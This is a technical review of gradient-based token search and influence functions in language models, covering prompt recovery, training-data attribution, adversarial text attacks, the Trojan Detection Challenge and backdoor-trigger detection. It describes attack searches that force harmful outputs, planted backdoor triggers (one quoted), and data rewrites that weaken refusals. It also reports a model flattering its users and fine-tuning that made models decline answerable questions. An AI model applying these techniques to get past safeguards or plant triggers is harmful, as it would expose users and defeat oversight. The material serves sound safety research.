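Wu and colleagues' GlitchMiner searches for glitch tokens and avoids large steps by estimating the model's uncertainty only for the 32 untested tokens nearest to the current one. It runs the model on the eight with the highest estimates, records any that the model fails to repeat, and continues from the token with the highest measured uncertainty.

Across ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens it tested. Magikarp, which looks for unusual embeddings and uses no gradient, found 554. Which method found more varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Magikarp had found more after 1,000 tests (664 to 568), but GlitchMiner had found more after 2,000 (1,164 to 935).

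GlitchMiner also worked when Wu and colleagues reduced the batch from eight tokens to one. At that size, it uses only the token with the highest gradient-based estimate, as HotFlip does, but chooses from just 32 neighbours. Because glitch tokens cluster together, this result is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate over short distances. A version that picks eight of the 32 neighbours at random would show how much the gradient contributes.

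A wrong choice also does less harm in GlitchMiner than in a search for a text. GlitchMiner has to test many tokens anyway, so choosing a normal token wastes only one test, whereas a bad replacement in a text stays there and changes the gradient for every later step.

The same restriction would seriously hinder a search for one particular text. Suppose the hidden prompt contains "magnet" where the current text has "the". The token "magnet" is probably not among the 32 nearest neighbours of "the", so the search would have to reach it through a chain of intermediate tokens, each of which has to improve the score. A search over the whole vocabulary can make the replacement in one step, but its estimate for that step will be less reliable.

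### Blends of tokens

Another way to avoid large steps is continuous relaxation, which lets the input lie between tokens during the search. Each position's embedding is a weighted average of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary. The search adjusts the weights by small amounts and recomputes the gradient every time, so each estimate covers only a short distance.

The error returns when the search converts the blend into real tokens, even if every gradient along the way was exact. Suppose three tokens have the one-number embeddings A = −1, B = 1 and C = 0.4, and the loss is the square of the embedding. A blend of 51% A and 49% B has an embedding of −0.02 and a loss of 0.0004. Choosing the token with the most weight gives A, which has a loss of 1. The best token is C, with a loss of 0.16, but it has no weight in the blend.

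Recovering a hidden prompt is a good test of this approach because there is a single right answer. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino et al., 2025) gave several methods the full logits a model produced for the token after a hidden prompt. The prompts were one to ten random tokens long, with 1,000 of each length. The main model was TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories.

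Their own method, SODA, starts with equal weights for every token. At each step it does the following:

1. It runs the model on the blend and moves the weights a small distance along the gradient.
2. It shrinks the scores behind the weights slightly towards zero, so that no token keeps its lead without continued support from the gradient.
3. It takes the token with the most weight at every position, runs the model on that real text, and stops if the logits match the target.

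SODA also clears the memory of past gradients every 50 steps and restarts from random scores every 1,500 steps. Its softmax is so sharp that a token whose score is 1 higher than all the others gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The blend is then close to a real token, which reduces the conversion error.

| Method | Whole prompt recovered | Tokens recovered in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 83.8% |
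| PEZ | 14.1% | 17.7% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 29.1% |

PEZ also adjusts continuous vectors, but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. Skapars and colleagues set the number of GCG steps so that the longest GCG runs took about as long as SODA's.

One in ten of the prompts had only one token, and trying all 50,257 possible tokens solves those. GCG's 11.8% is therefore little better than solving only the one-token prompts. But GCG recovered many more individual tokens than PEZ. It often seems to find part of a prompt and then get stuck, perhaps because the next improvement requires changing two tokens at once.

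It would be wrong to conclude from SODA's score that relaxation solves the problem of gradients for text. Skapars and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what mattered:

- With the blends alone, and none of the changes to how the search moves, it recovered 23.4% of the prompts. Adjusting the embeddings directly did about as well, at 24.6%.
- Without the shrinking, it recovered 20.0%.
- Without the resets, it recovered 44.2%.
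- With a standard correction to the step sizes that SODA leaves out, it recovered 45.5%.

Moving from token replacements to continuous inputs roughly doubled GCG's success rate, and the details of the search then more than tripled that higher rate. Most of SODA's advantage comes from avoiding or escaping dead ends rather than from more accurate gradients.

SODA's success rate still falls sharply as prompts get longer. On TinyStories, it recovered every prompt of up to three tokens, 98.5% of those with five, 66.0% with eight and 13.6% with ten. On Qwen-2.5-3B, which has a vocabulary three times as large, it recovered 42.4% of the five-token prompts and none with nine or ten. The number of possible prompts grows much faster than the success rate falls.

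Prompt recovery also depends on how much information the target contains. When the methods had only 25 tokens of the model's output and no logits, SODA recovered 3.6% of the prompts and GCG 1.7%. Different prompts can produce the same 25 tokens, so a search that matches the output exactly may still have found the wrong prompt. With full logits, SODA never returned a wrong prompt as a match. All its failures were searches that ended without an answer, which doesn't show that no matching prompt exists.

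Relaxation did less well in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, where PEZ and another relaxation method ranked behind the random-shortlist search. The difference in goals could explain this. When the goal is to recover a hidden prompt, the prompt is a real text with a loss of exactly zero, so no blend can have a lower loss. In other searches, a blend may reach a lower loss than any text can, and the search may then end at a blend far from every good text.

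### Recovering one token at a time

Gradients do much better when only one token is unknown. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) recovers a prompt from a model's internal activations at every position instead of from its output. In a left-to-right model, the activation at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The method, SipIt, can therefore recover the tokens one at a time, from left to right, using a gradient to decide which candidates to try first at each position.

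On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt had to try less than 0.25% of the vocabulary, which is at most 80 tokens for Mistral and about 320 for Llama. A random order would go through half the vocabulary on average before reaching the right token. The gradient's order therefore needed at least 200 times fewer tries than a random order, although Wang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the gradient's ranking and the true ranking on models of about the same size.

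The tasks differ in several ways that favour SipIt. It has the exact activation that the right token must produce, and it can confirm a match immediately. The earlier tokens are already correct, so the effect of the next one doesn't depend on tokens still to be changed. In a search for a whole text, the gradient at each position estimates the effect of a replacement while the neighbouring tokens are mostly wrong, and a token that belongs in the final text may not help until the others are in place.

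## Influence estimates and edits to training text

Unlike a prompt edit, an edit to the training text changes the model's parameters, so measuring its exact effect requires retraining the model. First-order estimates therefore save far more computation for training text than for prompts, but they are also much harder to check.

### The influence formula

Influence functions come from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. Suppose a developer has trained a model on n examples and found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss J. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

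∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

When ε changes, θ has to change as well to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0

H is a Hessian again, but this time it contains the second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. Solving for dθ/dε and applying the chain rule gives the influence of z on any output f:

df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

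The gradient ∇L(z) describes how training on z changes the parameters, and ∇f describes how the output depends on them. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. If the average loss hardly curves in some direction, the other examples do little to limit movement in that direction, so even a small gradient along it moves the parameters a long way.

A researcher computes H⁻¹∇f once for each output, and then needs only one gradient and one dot product per training example.

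### Deleting an example and editing its tokens

Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, which is a finite step. Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss on each example is ½(θ − z)², and the examples are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Training sets θ to their average, 3. H is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on θ is +3. The estimated change in θ from deleting it is therefore −¼ × 3 = −0.75. Retraining without it lowers θ by 1, to 2, the average of the remaining examples.

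The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples, including the deleted one. In this model, deleting k of n examples has n/(n − k) times the predicted effect. The error is negligible for one document in a million, but the effect of deleting half the data is twice the estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that influence functions also tend to underestimate the effects of deletions in logistic regression, especially when the model has at least about as many parameters as examples. Fine-tuning a language model usually meets that condition, with billions of parameters and perhaps tens of thousands of examples.

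To estimate the effect of an edit, Koh and Liang move the weight 1/n from the original text z to the edited text z′:

predicted change = −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ · (∇L(z′) − ∇L(z))

This works for edits of any size, because it uses the actual gradient of the edited text. The only approximation is treating the parameters' response to the shift in weight as linear. But every candidate edit needs its own backward pass, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, a 200-token document has about 10 million possible single-token replacements.

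Ranking them all takes a second approximation, that the training gradient changes linearly as one embedding moves to another. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute s = H⁻¹∇f.
2. Take the dot product of s with ∇L(z), which is a single number, and differentiate it with respect to the embedding of the token to be replaced. Call the result G.
3. For a replacement of token u with token v, the predicted change in f is −(1/n) G · (e_v − e_u).

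The last step is the same dot product as for a prompt edit, with G in place of g. It accounts for the token only as an input to later positions. The token is also the target for the prediction at the previous position, so a full estimate has to include the effect of changing that target.

The second approximation can fail even where the first is exact. Suppose a model with one parameter has ten training examples, and the loss on each is ½θ² + θ · tanh(x), where x stands for the text. Training sets θ to minus the average of tanh(x). Changing one example from x = 3 to x = −1 raises θ by 0.176, as the formula with the two gradients predicts. The version for ranking token edits uses the slope of tanh at 3 and predicts a rise of only 0.004. In a language model both approximations add errors, and a researcher who sees only the final estimate can't tell how much error came from each.

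### Approximating the curvature

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. The usual substitute is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied to large language models.

EK-FAC first ignores curvature between layers. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is the product of a and the gradient δ at the layer's output. EK-FAC assumes that a and δ are statistically independent, so it can replace the layer's full curvature matrix with two smaller matrices, one for a and one for δ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries and the smaller ones have a million each.

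The two small tables give a set of directions in parameter space, but their estimates of the curvature along those directions can be poor. EK-FAC therefore re-estimates the curvature along each direction as the average squared component of the training examples' gradients in that direction. Researchers also add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, because dividing by a curvature close to zero would make the influence estimate extremely large.

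### A nearby response instead of retraining

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, studied how much this matters. They deleted single examples from the training data of small networks and compared the estimated change in test loss with three measured ones. These are the Pearson correlations for networks that recognise handwritten digits:

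| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The proximal response in the last column is the result of a different kind of training. It starts from the finished model and raises the loss on the deleted example, with one penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data and another for moving the parameters. The penalty on predictions is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its own linear approximation around the current predictions:

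D(y, y₀) = L(y) − L(y₀) − ∇L(y₀) · (y − y₀)

Removing the linear part makes the finished model the minimum of the new objective, even if the developer stopped training early. Any change from that model is then due to deleting the example, not to extra training.

Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the estimates measure something other than the effect of retraining: they start from the finished model instead of from scratch, keep the parameters close to that model's, and leave out the effect of further training. The other two are approximation errors, one from the linear approximation and one from inverting the curvature matrix approximately. The first three parts were much larger in most networks, including a small transformer. The linear error grew sharply when more examples were removed.

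*Steering by Influence* (2026) accordingly describes the damped formula as the exact influence for a different object. Some newer work no longer uses retraining as the standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for instance, judges its estimates for groups of examples against the proximal response. That is a fair test of the mathematics, and Bae and colleagues show that the proximal response can help find mislabelled examples. But a developer who wants to know whether a model would still behave badly if it had never seen a certain text needs to predict the result of retraining, and the middle columns of the table suggest that the estimates can be useless for that.

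### One training step and thousands

Over a single training step, first-order predictions can be almost perfect. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14 to 472 million parameters. In every model, the loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed abruptly after roughly 5,000 steps. At checkpoints throughout training, they measured each token's loss at points along the next parameter update. The slope of a token's loss at the start of the update gave the first-order prediction for that token.

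After the slowdown, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was close to 1.0. The loss also curved less along the updates than it had early in training, which tends to make first-order estimates more accurate.

If the update is a plain gradient step of size η on example z, the predicted change in f is

−η ∇f · ∇L(z)

This is the influence formula without H⁻¹. It describes the effect of one more step on z now, while retraining without z changes an earlier step and every step after it. In a convex problem, the later steps shrink the difference between the two runs because both converge to the same minimum, but in a neural network they can enlarge it. If each step enlarged the difference by just 0.1%, it would grow 2.7 times over 1,000 steps and about 22,000 times over 10,000. Mircea and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of gradients covers only single steps, so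 the near-perfect correlation doesn't extend to retraining.

### Influence scores for single tokens

A training document can contain thousands of tokens, of which only a few may teach the behaviour in question. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too, and a researcher can split the influence score in the same way:

influence of token j = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(token j, given the tokens before it)

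Splitting an influence estimate by token adds no new error, but the scores are easy to misread. A token's score estimates the effect of giving more or less weight to the prediction of that token, not the effect of replacing the token. A replacement would also change the context for every later prediction in the document.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used token scores to make language models less toxic. They first tried the standard approach of scoring whole documents. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents by their influence on toxic completions, deleted the top ones and retrained. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

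High-scoring documents often contained ordinary words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity, so Coalson and colleagues subtracted each token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones. Taking the highest-scoring tokens still didn't work well, so they favoured documents with many high-scoring tokens and included the neighbours of each chosen token. They selected 2% of all tokens this way and trained new models to make those tokens less likely instead of more likely. This cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten.

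In the formula, the new training changes a selected token's weight from 1 to −1, while deletion changes it from 1 to 0, so a first-order estimate would predict that the new training has twice the effect of deleting the same tokens. The measured difference was far larger, but the two experiments also selected different text, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the penalty. The result shows that influence scores can help find text worth suppressing, after a good deal of adjustment.

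A developer can compute the scores with a smaller model than the one they want to change. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one graphics card. A 160-million-parameter model with faster arithmetic took 7.5 hours, and the selected tokens still worked for larger models.

### Rewriting compared with reweighting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several changes to the same influential examples. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long until AI takes over the world. The output f was the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 such questions. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction-response pairs and scored every pair with EK-FAC.

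A positive score predicts that giving a pair more weight would increase abstention, and a negative score predicts the opposite. Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 pairs at the top of the ranking and the 1,600 at the bottom. They changed one set at a time in one of four ways, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order:

- They deleted the pairs.
- They doubled the pairs' weight.
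- They kept the instructions but replaced every response with an abstention.
- They kept the instructions but replaced every response with a statement of willingness to comply.

They also made the same changes to randomly chosen pairs.

Deletion and doubling are the changes closest to what the scores predict, but their effects were weak and inconsistent. Neither reliably did better than the same change to random pairs, and some of these changes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 pairs instead of 1,600, did not produce a consistent pattern either.

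Rewriting the responses worked much better. This is how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions when the new responses were abstentions, in percent:

| Model | No change | Random pairs rewritten | Top of ranking rewritten | Bottom of ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
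| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting influential pairs raised abstention by 7 to 21 points, compared with 0 to 6 points for random pairs. Statements of compliance lowered abstention, and rewriting more pairs generally had a larger effect in both directions. The gains were largest on the kinds of questions Luo and colleagues used to compute the scores. The models also declined more questions they should have answered. In Qwen, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 74.6% to as low as 63.8%.

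The comparison with random pairs is good evidence that influence scores find examples worth rewriting. On OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues also tried selecting pairs by their loss, by simpler gradient scores and by probing the model's internals for signs of unanswerable questions. Selecting by influence scores gave the strongest lasting effects.

But the experiment doesn't confirm the predictions made from the scores, because rewriting either the top or the bottom of the ranking moved the model in the same direction, even though their scores have opposite signs. Ranking pairs by the absolute size of their scores, which discards the sign, also worked well. The scores seem to identify text relevant to abstention, whether or not the original response encouraged it.

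Pairs chosen with one model's scores worked for other models too, even when the scores differed in sign. Gemma's 1,600 lowest-scoring pairs had a 12.5% to 15.2% overlap with the 1,600 highest-scoring pairs of each other model, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Yet pairs chosen with OLMo2-1B's scores were generally better targets for rewriting than random pairs in all three other models.

Gradient size may partly explain the difference between the two kinds of change. A response that is already likely under the model has a small gradient, so doubling or removing it changes little, while an unlikely new response has a large gradient. Koh and Liang's formula for rewriting uses the difference between the gradients of the old and new responses, which Luo and colleagues computed at a fixed checkpoint. This estimate correctly predicted that the new responses would increase abstention. The predicted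 change was largest for pairs from the bottom of the ranking, which fits the measured effects in three of the four models. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the predicted sizes matched the measured ones.

The weak results for deletion and doubling don't show that the formula is wrong for tiny changes either, because an influence score can be correct for tiny changes and still not help in deciding what to delete. The formula predicts a change in log-probability, but Luo and colleagues counted abstentions, and a small change in probability may not alter any answers. They also changed 1,600 pairs at once and retrained from the base model, which introduces all the differences that Bae and colleagues identified.

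A second experiment measured how well OLMo2-7B refuses harmful requests. Deleting or doubling influential pairs left its HarmBench score, originally 0.84, between 0.82 and 0.86. Replacing responses with statements of compliance lowered the score to 0.42 for the pairs ranked highest by influence, 0.58 for those ranked lowest and 0.63 for random pairs. On WildJailbreak requests, however, replacing responses in random pairs lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.35, about as far as for the highest-ranked pairs (0.33) and further than for the lowest-ranked (0.47). The evidence for selecting examples by influence is therefore weaker for refusals than for abstention.

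### Edits chosen by gradient

Luo and colleagues used influence estimates to choose the examples but wrote the new responses without them. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also used first-order estimates to choose the edits, so their work tests both approximations together. They edited a small share of the training data to make a chosen output more likely, then repeated the last part of training.

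The probability of the chosen output rose in all 2,000 experiments with image classifiers. Experiments with a small language model trained on children's stories tried to make it favour one animal word over another. The chosen word's probability usually rose, and on average it rose more than the probabilities of other animal words, so the estimates contained some information about direction. But the model's top prediction rarely changed. Rosser and colleagues report that the effects shrank with longer retraining, and they see no good evidence that such edits would survive a full training run.

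Whole-token steps can't be the only reason for the weak results. In another experiment, Rosser and colleagues trained a transformer on a simple cipher and let the edits move embeddings to points that match no token. The edits still had little effect where the model was confident. Other likely causes are rougher influence estimates and, for the story model, the much larger amount of unedited text.

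An alternative to choosing edits by gradient is to instruct a language model to rewrite the text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tested both as ways to make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy. It avoided the inverse Hessian, which it calls infeasible for large language models. Rewriting on instruction gave the strongest results, cutting the copy's accuracy by up to 61.3%.

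### Tracing a behaviour to its source

A developer who finds that a model flatters its users may want to know which training text caused the flattery. To test whether influence scores can identify the text responsible for a behavior, researchers need cases where they already know which text it was.

To create such cases, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, so the removed sentences were the likely source of those answers. The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as matching "himself" to "the boy", and facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland.

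They then ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the right answer than a wrong one. On average, sentences with the property scored higher than the others for most patterns, methods and amounts of training data. The very top of the ranking was less reliable. These are the best shares of the top ten sentences that had the property, in the models trained on the most data:

| Property | Share of the top ten |
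|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Even the figures for facts are far better than chance. If 500 sentences out of 5 million mention both names, a random sample of ten would include such a sentence about once in 1,000 tries. But a keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexives every time and matched the best influence method for word order in questions. It did worse on the other properties.

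Many of the remaining sentences in the top ten were indirectly relevant. For reflexives, they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which also match a pronoun to a person. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these may have helped the model, because a name that appears often becomes a more likely answer to many questions. Others were fragments such as a city and a date, and Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to a normalisation step that favours very short sentences.

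Among the methods, a version of EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction was the most consistent, and comparing gradients without any curvature was the weakest. This suggests that even a rough approximation of H⁻¹ adds useful information.

It was uncertain which sentences the models had learned facts from. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, from about 20%, so the models still answered correctly for most of the facts they had learned. Each model was also trained only once, so some answers may have differed by chance. The ranking used a known wrong answer for comparison. Without one, it worked about as well for some properties but less well for reflexives and words like "anymore".

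When training data has been deliberately corrupted, the source of the resulting misbehaviour is also known. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues found that EK-FAC couldn't reliably trace a single example of such misbehaviour to the corrupted part of the training data, so low influence scores don't rule out sabotage of a dataset.

These tests support using influence scores to find candidate documents. If the developer's top-scoring documents are full of flattery, the developer has good reason to examine them and others like them. The scores are much weaker evidence that the model's flattery came from those particular documents, since a high score can also come from a related pattern or a common word.

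The developer can claim that a group of documents caused the flattery only if retraining without them reduces it more than retraining without a random group of the same size. The developer needs several training runs of each kind to rule out chance. If full retraining is too expensive, the developer can repeat only the fine-tuning, which tests whether the behaviour came from the fine-tuning data. The developer can also test a smaller model, but the result applies to the larger model only if both learn the behaviour from the same text.

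A claim that a single document caused a behavior is harder to support, even with retraining. If 1,000 documents push a model toward the same behavior, removing any one of them may change nothing, and each may have a low influence score even though together they are the whole cause of the behavior.

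## What a failed token search shows about a model's safety

A developer who runs a token search against a model and finds nothing harmful might conclude that the model is safe. "Safe" could mean that the model is robust, so that no input an attacker can send will make it behave harmfully. It could also mean that the model has no backdoor (sometimes called a trojan), a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears.

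If a search finds text that makes the model misbehave, the quality of the gradient estimates no longer matters, because the search has already run the model on that text. A failed search may mean that no such text exists or that the search missed it. Poor gradient estimates make a miss more likely, so failure in a weaker search is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

Successful searches need checking too. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen word, but in a few cases the model used the word and then added that it was joking. Many searches look for a text that makes the model begin its answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help". Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, found that Llama-2 often began this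 way and then refused. A text that does produce the harmful behaviour shows that the model isn't robust, but not that it has a backdoor, because models also respond to some texts in ways nobody planned.

### Image defences that hid the gradient

Suppose a defence for an image classifier rounds the brightness of every pixel to one of ten levels. The slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixels. Larger changes can still alter the classifier's answer, so images that fool it still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

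Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking and had seemed to withstand gradient-based attacks. For steps like rounding, the researchers ran the model normally but computed the gradient as if the step weren't there. They defeated six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, reducing it to 55%.

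They also listed five warning signs of gradient masking:

- One large gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.
- Random sampling finds harmful images that the gradient misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Defences can pass all five checks and still fail against stronger or specially designed attacks, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

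A language model's gradient can be a poor guide for token search even if nobody has masked it, because of saturation and the distance between tokens. On Llama-3, random candidates did about as well as gradient-selected ones for the same running time. In an image model, a result like that would be a reason to suspect masking. Training can make the problem worse. Straznickas and colleagues report that the organisers of the competition they entered had trained the models to resist standard token searches such as GCG and PEZ.

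### Searching for an answer that exists

To find out whether searches failed because the models were robust or because the searches were weak, Carlini and colleagues built tests in which a solution was certain to exist. They looked for passages after which GPT-2 nearly always produces the same next token. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but after "The first name [Barack", a closing bracket is likely instead. They tried up to a million random texts in front of each passage and chose as the target an output that appeared about once in a million tries. A search passed if it found any text that produced this output.

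They tested two gradient-based methods. ARCA uses gradients to choose candidate tokens and then measures the best ones, while GBDA adjusts a probability for every token at each position. These are the shares of tests they passed, in percent:

| Tokens the search could change | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
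| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

Carlini and colleagues also used both methods to try to make Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic language, produce toxic words. ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. ARCA's failures are weak evidence that Vicuna has few harmful inputs, because ARCA missed 89% of the solutions in a model that should have been easier to attack. The results do support the narrower claim that Vicuna was harder than GPT-2 to attack with ARCA, which succeeded on GPT-2 in 67% to 84% of cases.

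Attacks through images succeeded every time on four chat models that accept pictures, including two versions of a model built on Vicuna. The vectors from an image don't have to match any token, so this didn't prove that a successful text attack existed. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would find one. GCG appeared the following month, and when Wang and colleagues later tested it on a newer version of Vicuna, it succeeded on nearly all the harmful requests they tried. The task was different, but inferring from ARCA's failures that such models were robust to text attacks would have been a serious mistake.

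The pass rate on tests like these may also overstate how often a search would find real harmful inputs. Each target was common enough to appear in about a million random tries, and a search may be much less likely to find something rarer.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether searches could recover known triggers. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of 100 malicious outputs, such as damaging computer commands, had ten triggers. One trigger was the harmless-looking sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Entrants received the original model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the other 800 triggers.

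The organisers scored entries in two ways, both based on how many short word sequences two texts share. Recall measured how closely the submitted texts matched the planted triggers. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output matched the malicious output when it received a submitted text. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

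| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers (UAT) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Random sentences in the style of the known triggers have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 because of accidental matches. The winning entry's texts were therefore no closer to the planted triggers than guesses, although they produced the malicious outputs almost every time. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, say that no entrant identified the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between recall and the success rate at producing malicious outputs grows with model size, but leaves this to future research.

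The two GCG rows show how much a failure can depend on details of the search. Both versions use the same kind of gradient estimate, yet the public version scored 0.068 and the one by Straznickas and colleagues scored 0.987. Straznickas and colleagues gave extra weight to the least likely token of the output, because one wrong token can make the rest wrong too. They also tuned the settings, which cut the average search from 120 seconds to 17. When they started from triggers for other outputs, they sometimes produced the new output within one to three steps, even though the two outputs had nothing in common. A developer who had run only the public version could easily have concluded that these outputs were nearly impossible to trigger.

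More accurate gradients would probably not have helped anyone find the planted triggers. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger, it stayed there only 33% of the time. In the other cases, it moved to a text that made the malicious output more likely. In an earlier round, whose models the organisers had trained less carefully, it stayed only 5.5% of the time. The planted triggers were usually not the texts that scored best in the search, so even a perfect search would usually have returned something else. The team tried changing the score to favour planted triggers, but this did not work.

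A backdoor is hard to detect by searching for a text that produces a suspicious output. If a strong search can force the same output from a clean model, finding such a text is no evidence of a backdoor. The developer would have to show that the search succeeds much more easily on the suspect model than on clean ones.

In other cases the search misses a better answer. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to respond to the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four gradient-based searches that had to find both the trigger and the output. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and output. A researcher who didn't know about the planted trigger could have taken 4.5 as a sign that there was nothing to find.

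### Recovering triggers with more than gradients

Newer methods recover more triggers, mainly by using information that the gradient at one text doesn't contain. BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, looks for the malicious output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed output tends to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model continues the same way whatever the prompt. On 153 models, it achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

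Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, search for backdoor triggers without using gradients. Their method relies on models often memorising the examples that taught them a backdoor. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and sample continuations under 510 different settings. They then collect strings that recur in the results and place each one before ordinary questions. A string is suspicious if it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable, and leads to answers that differ from the usual ones.

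The method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and 5 of 6 models trained to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. BAIT's detection rates on the fixed-output models were lower, between 43% and 92% in the three model families where it finished within 24 hours.

These are good results, but they cover a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of them. They also chose the final check to suit the backdoor's behaviour. For the fixed output, they compared the answers with each other, and for the other task, they scanned the code. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the search didn't need to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

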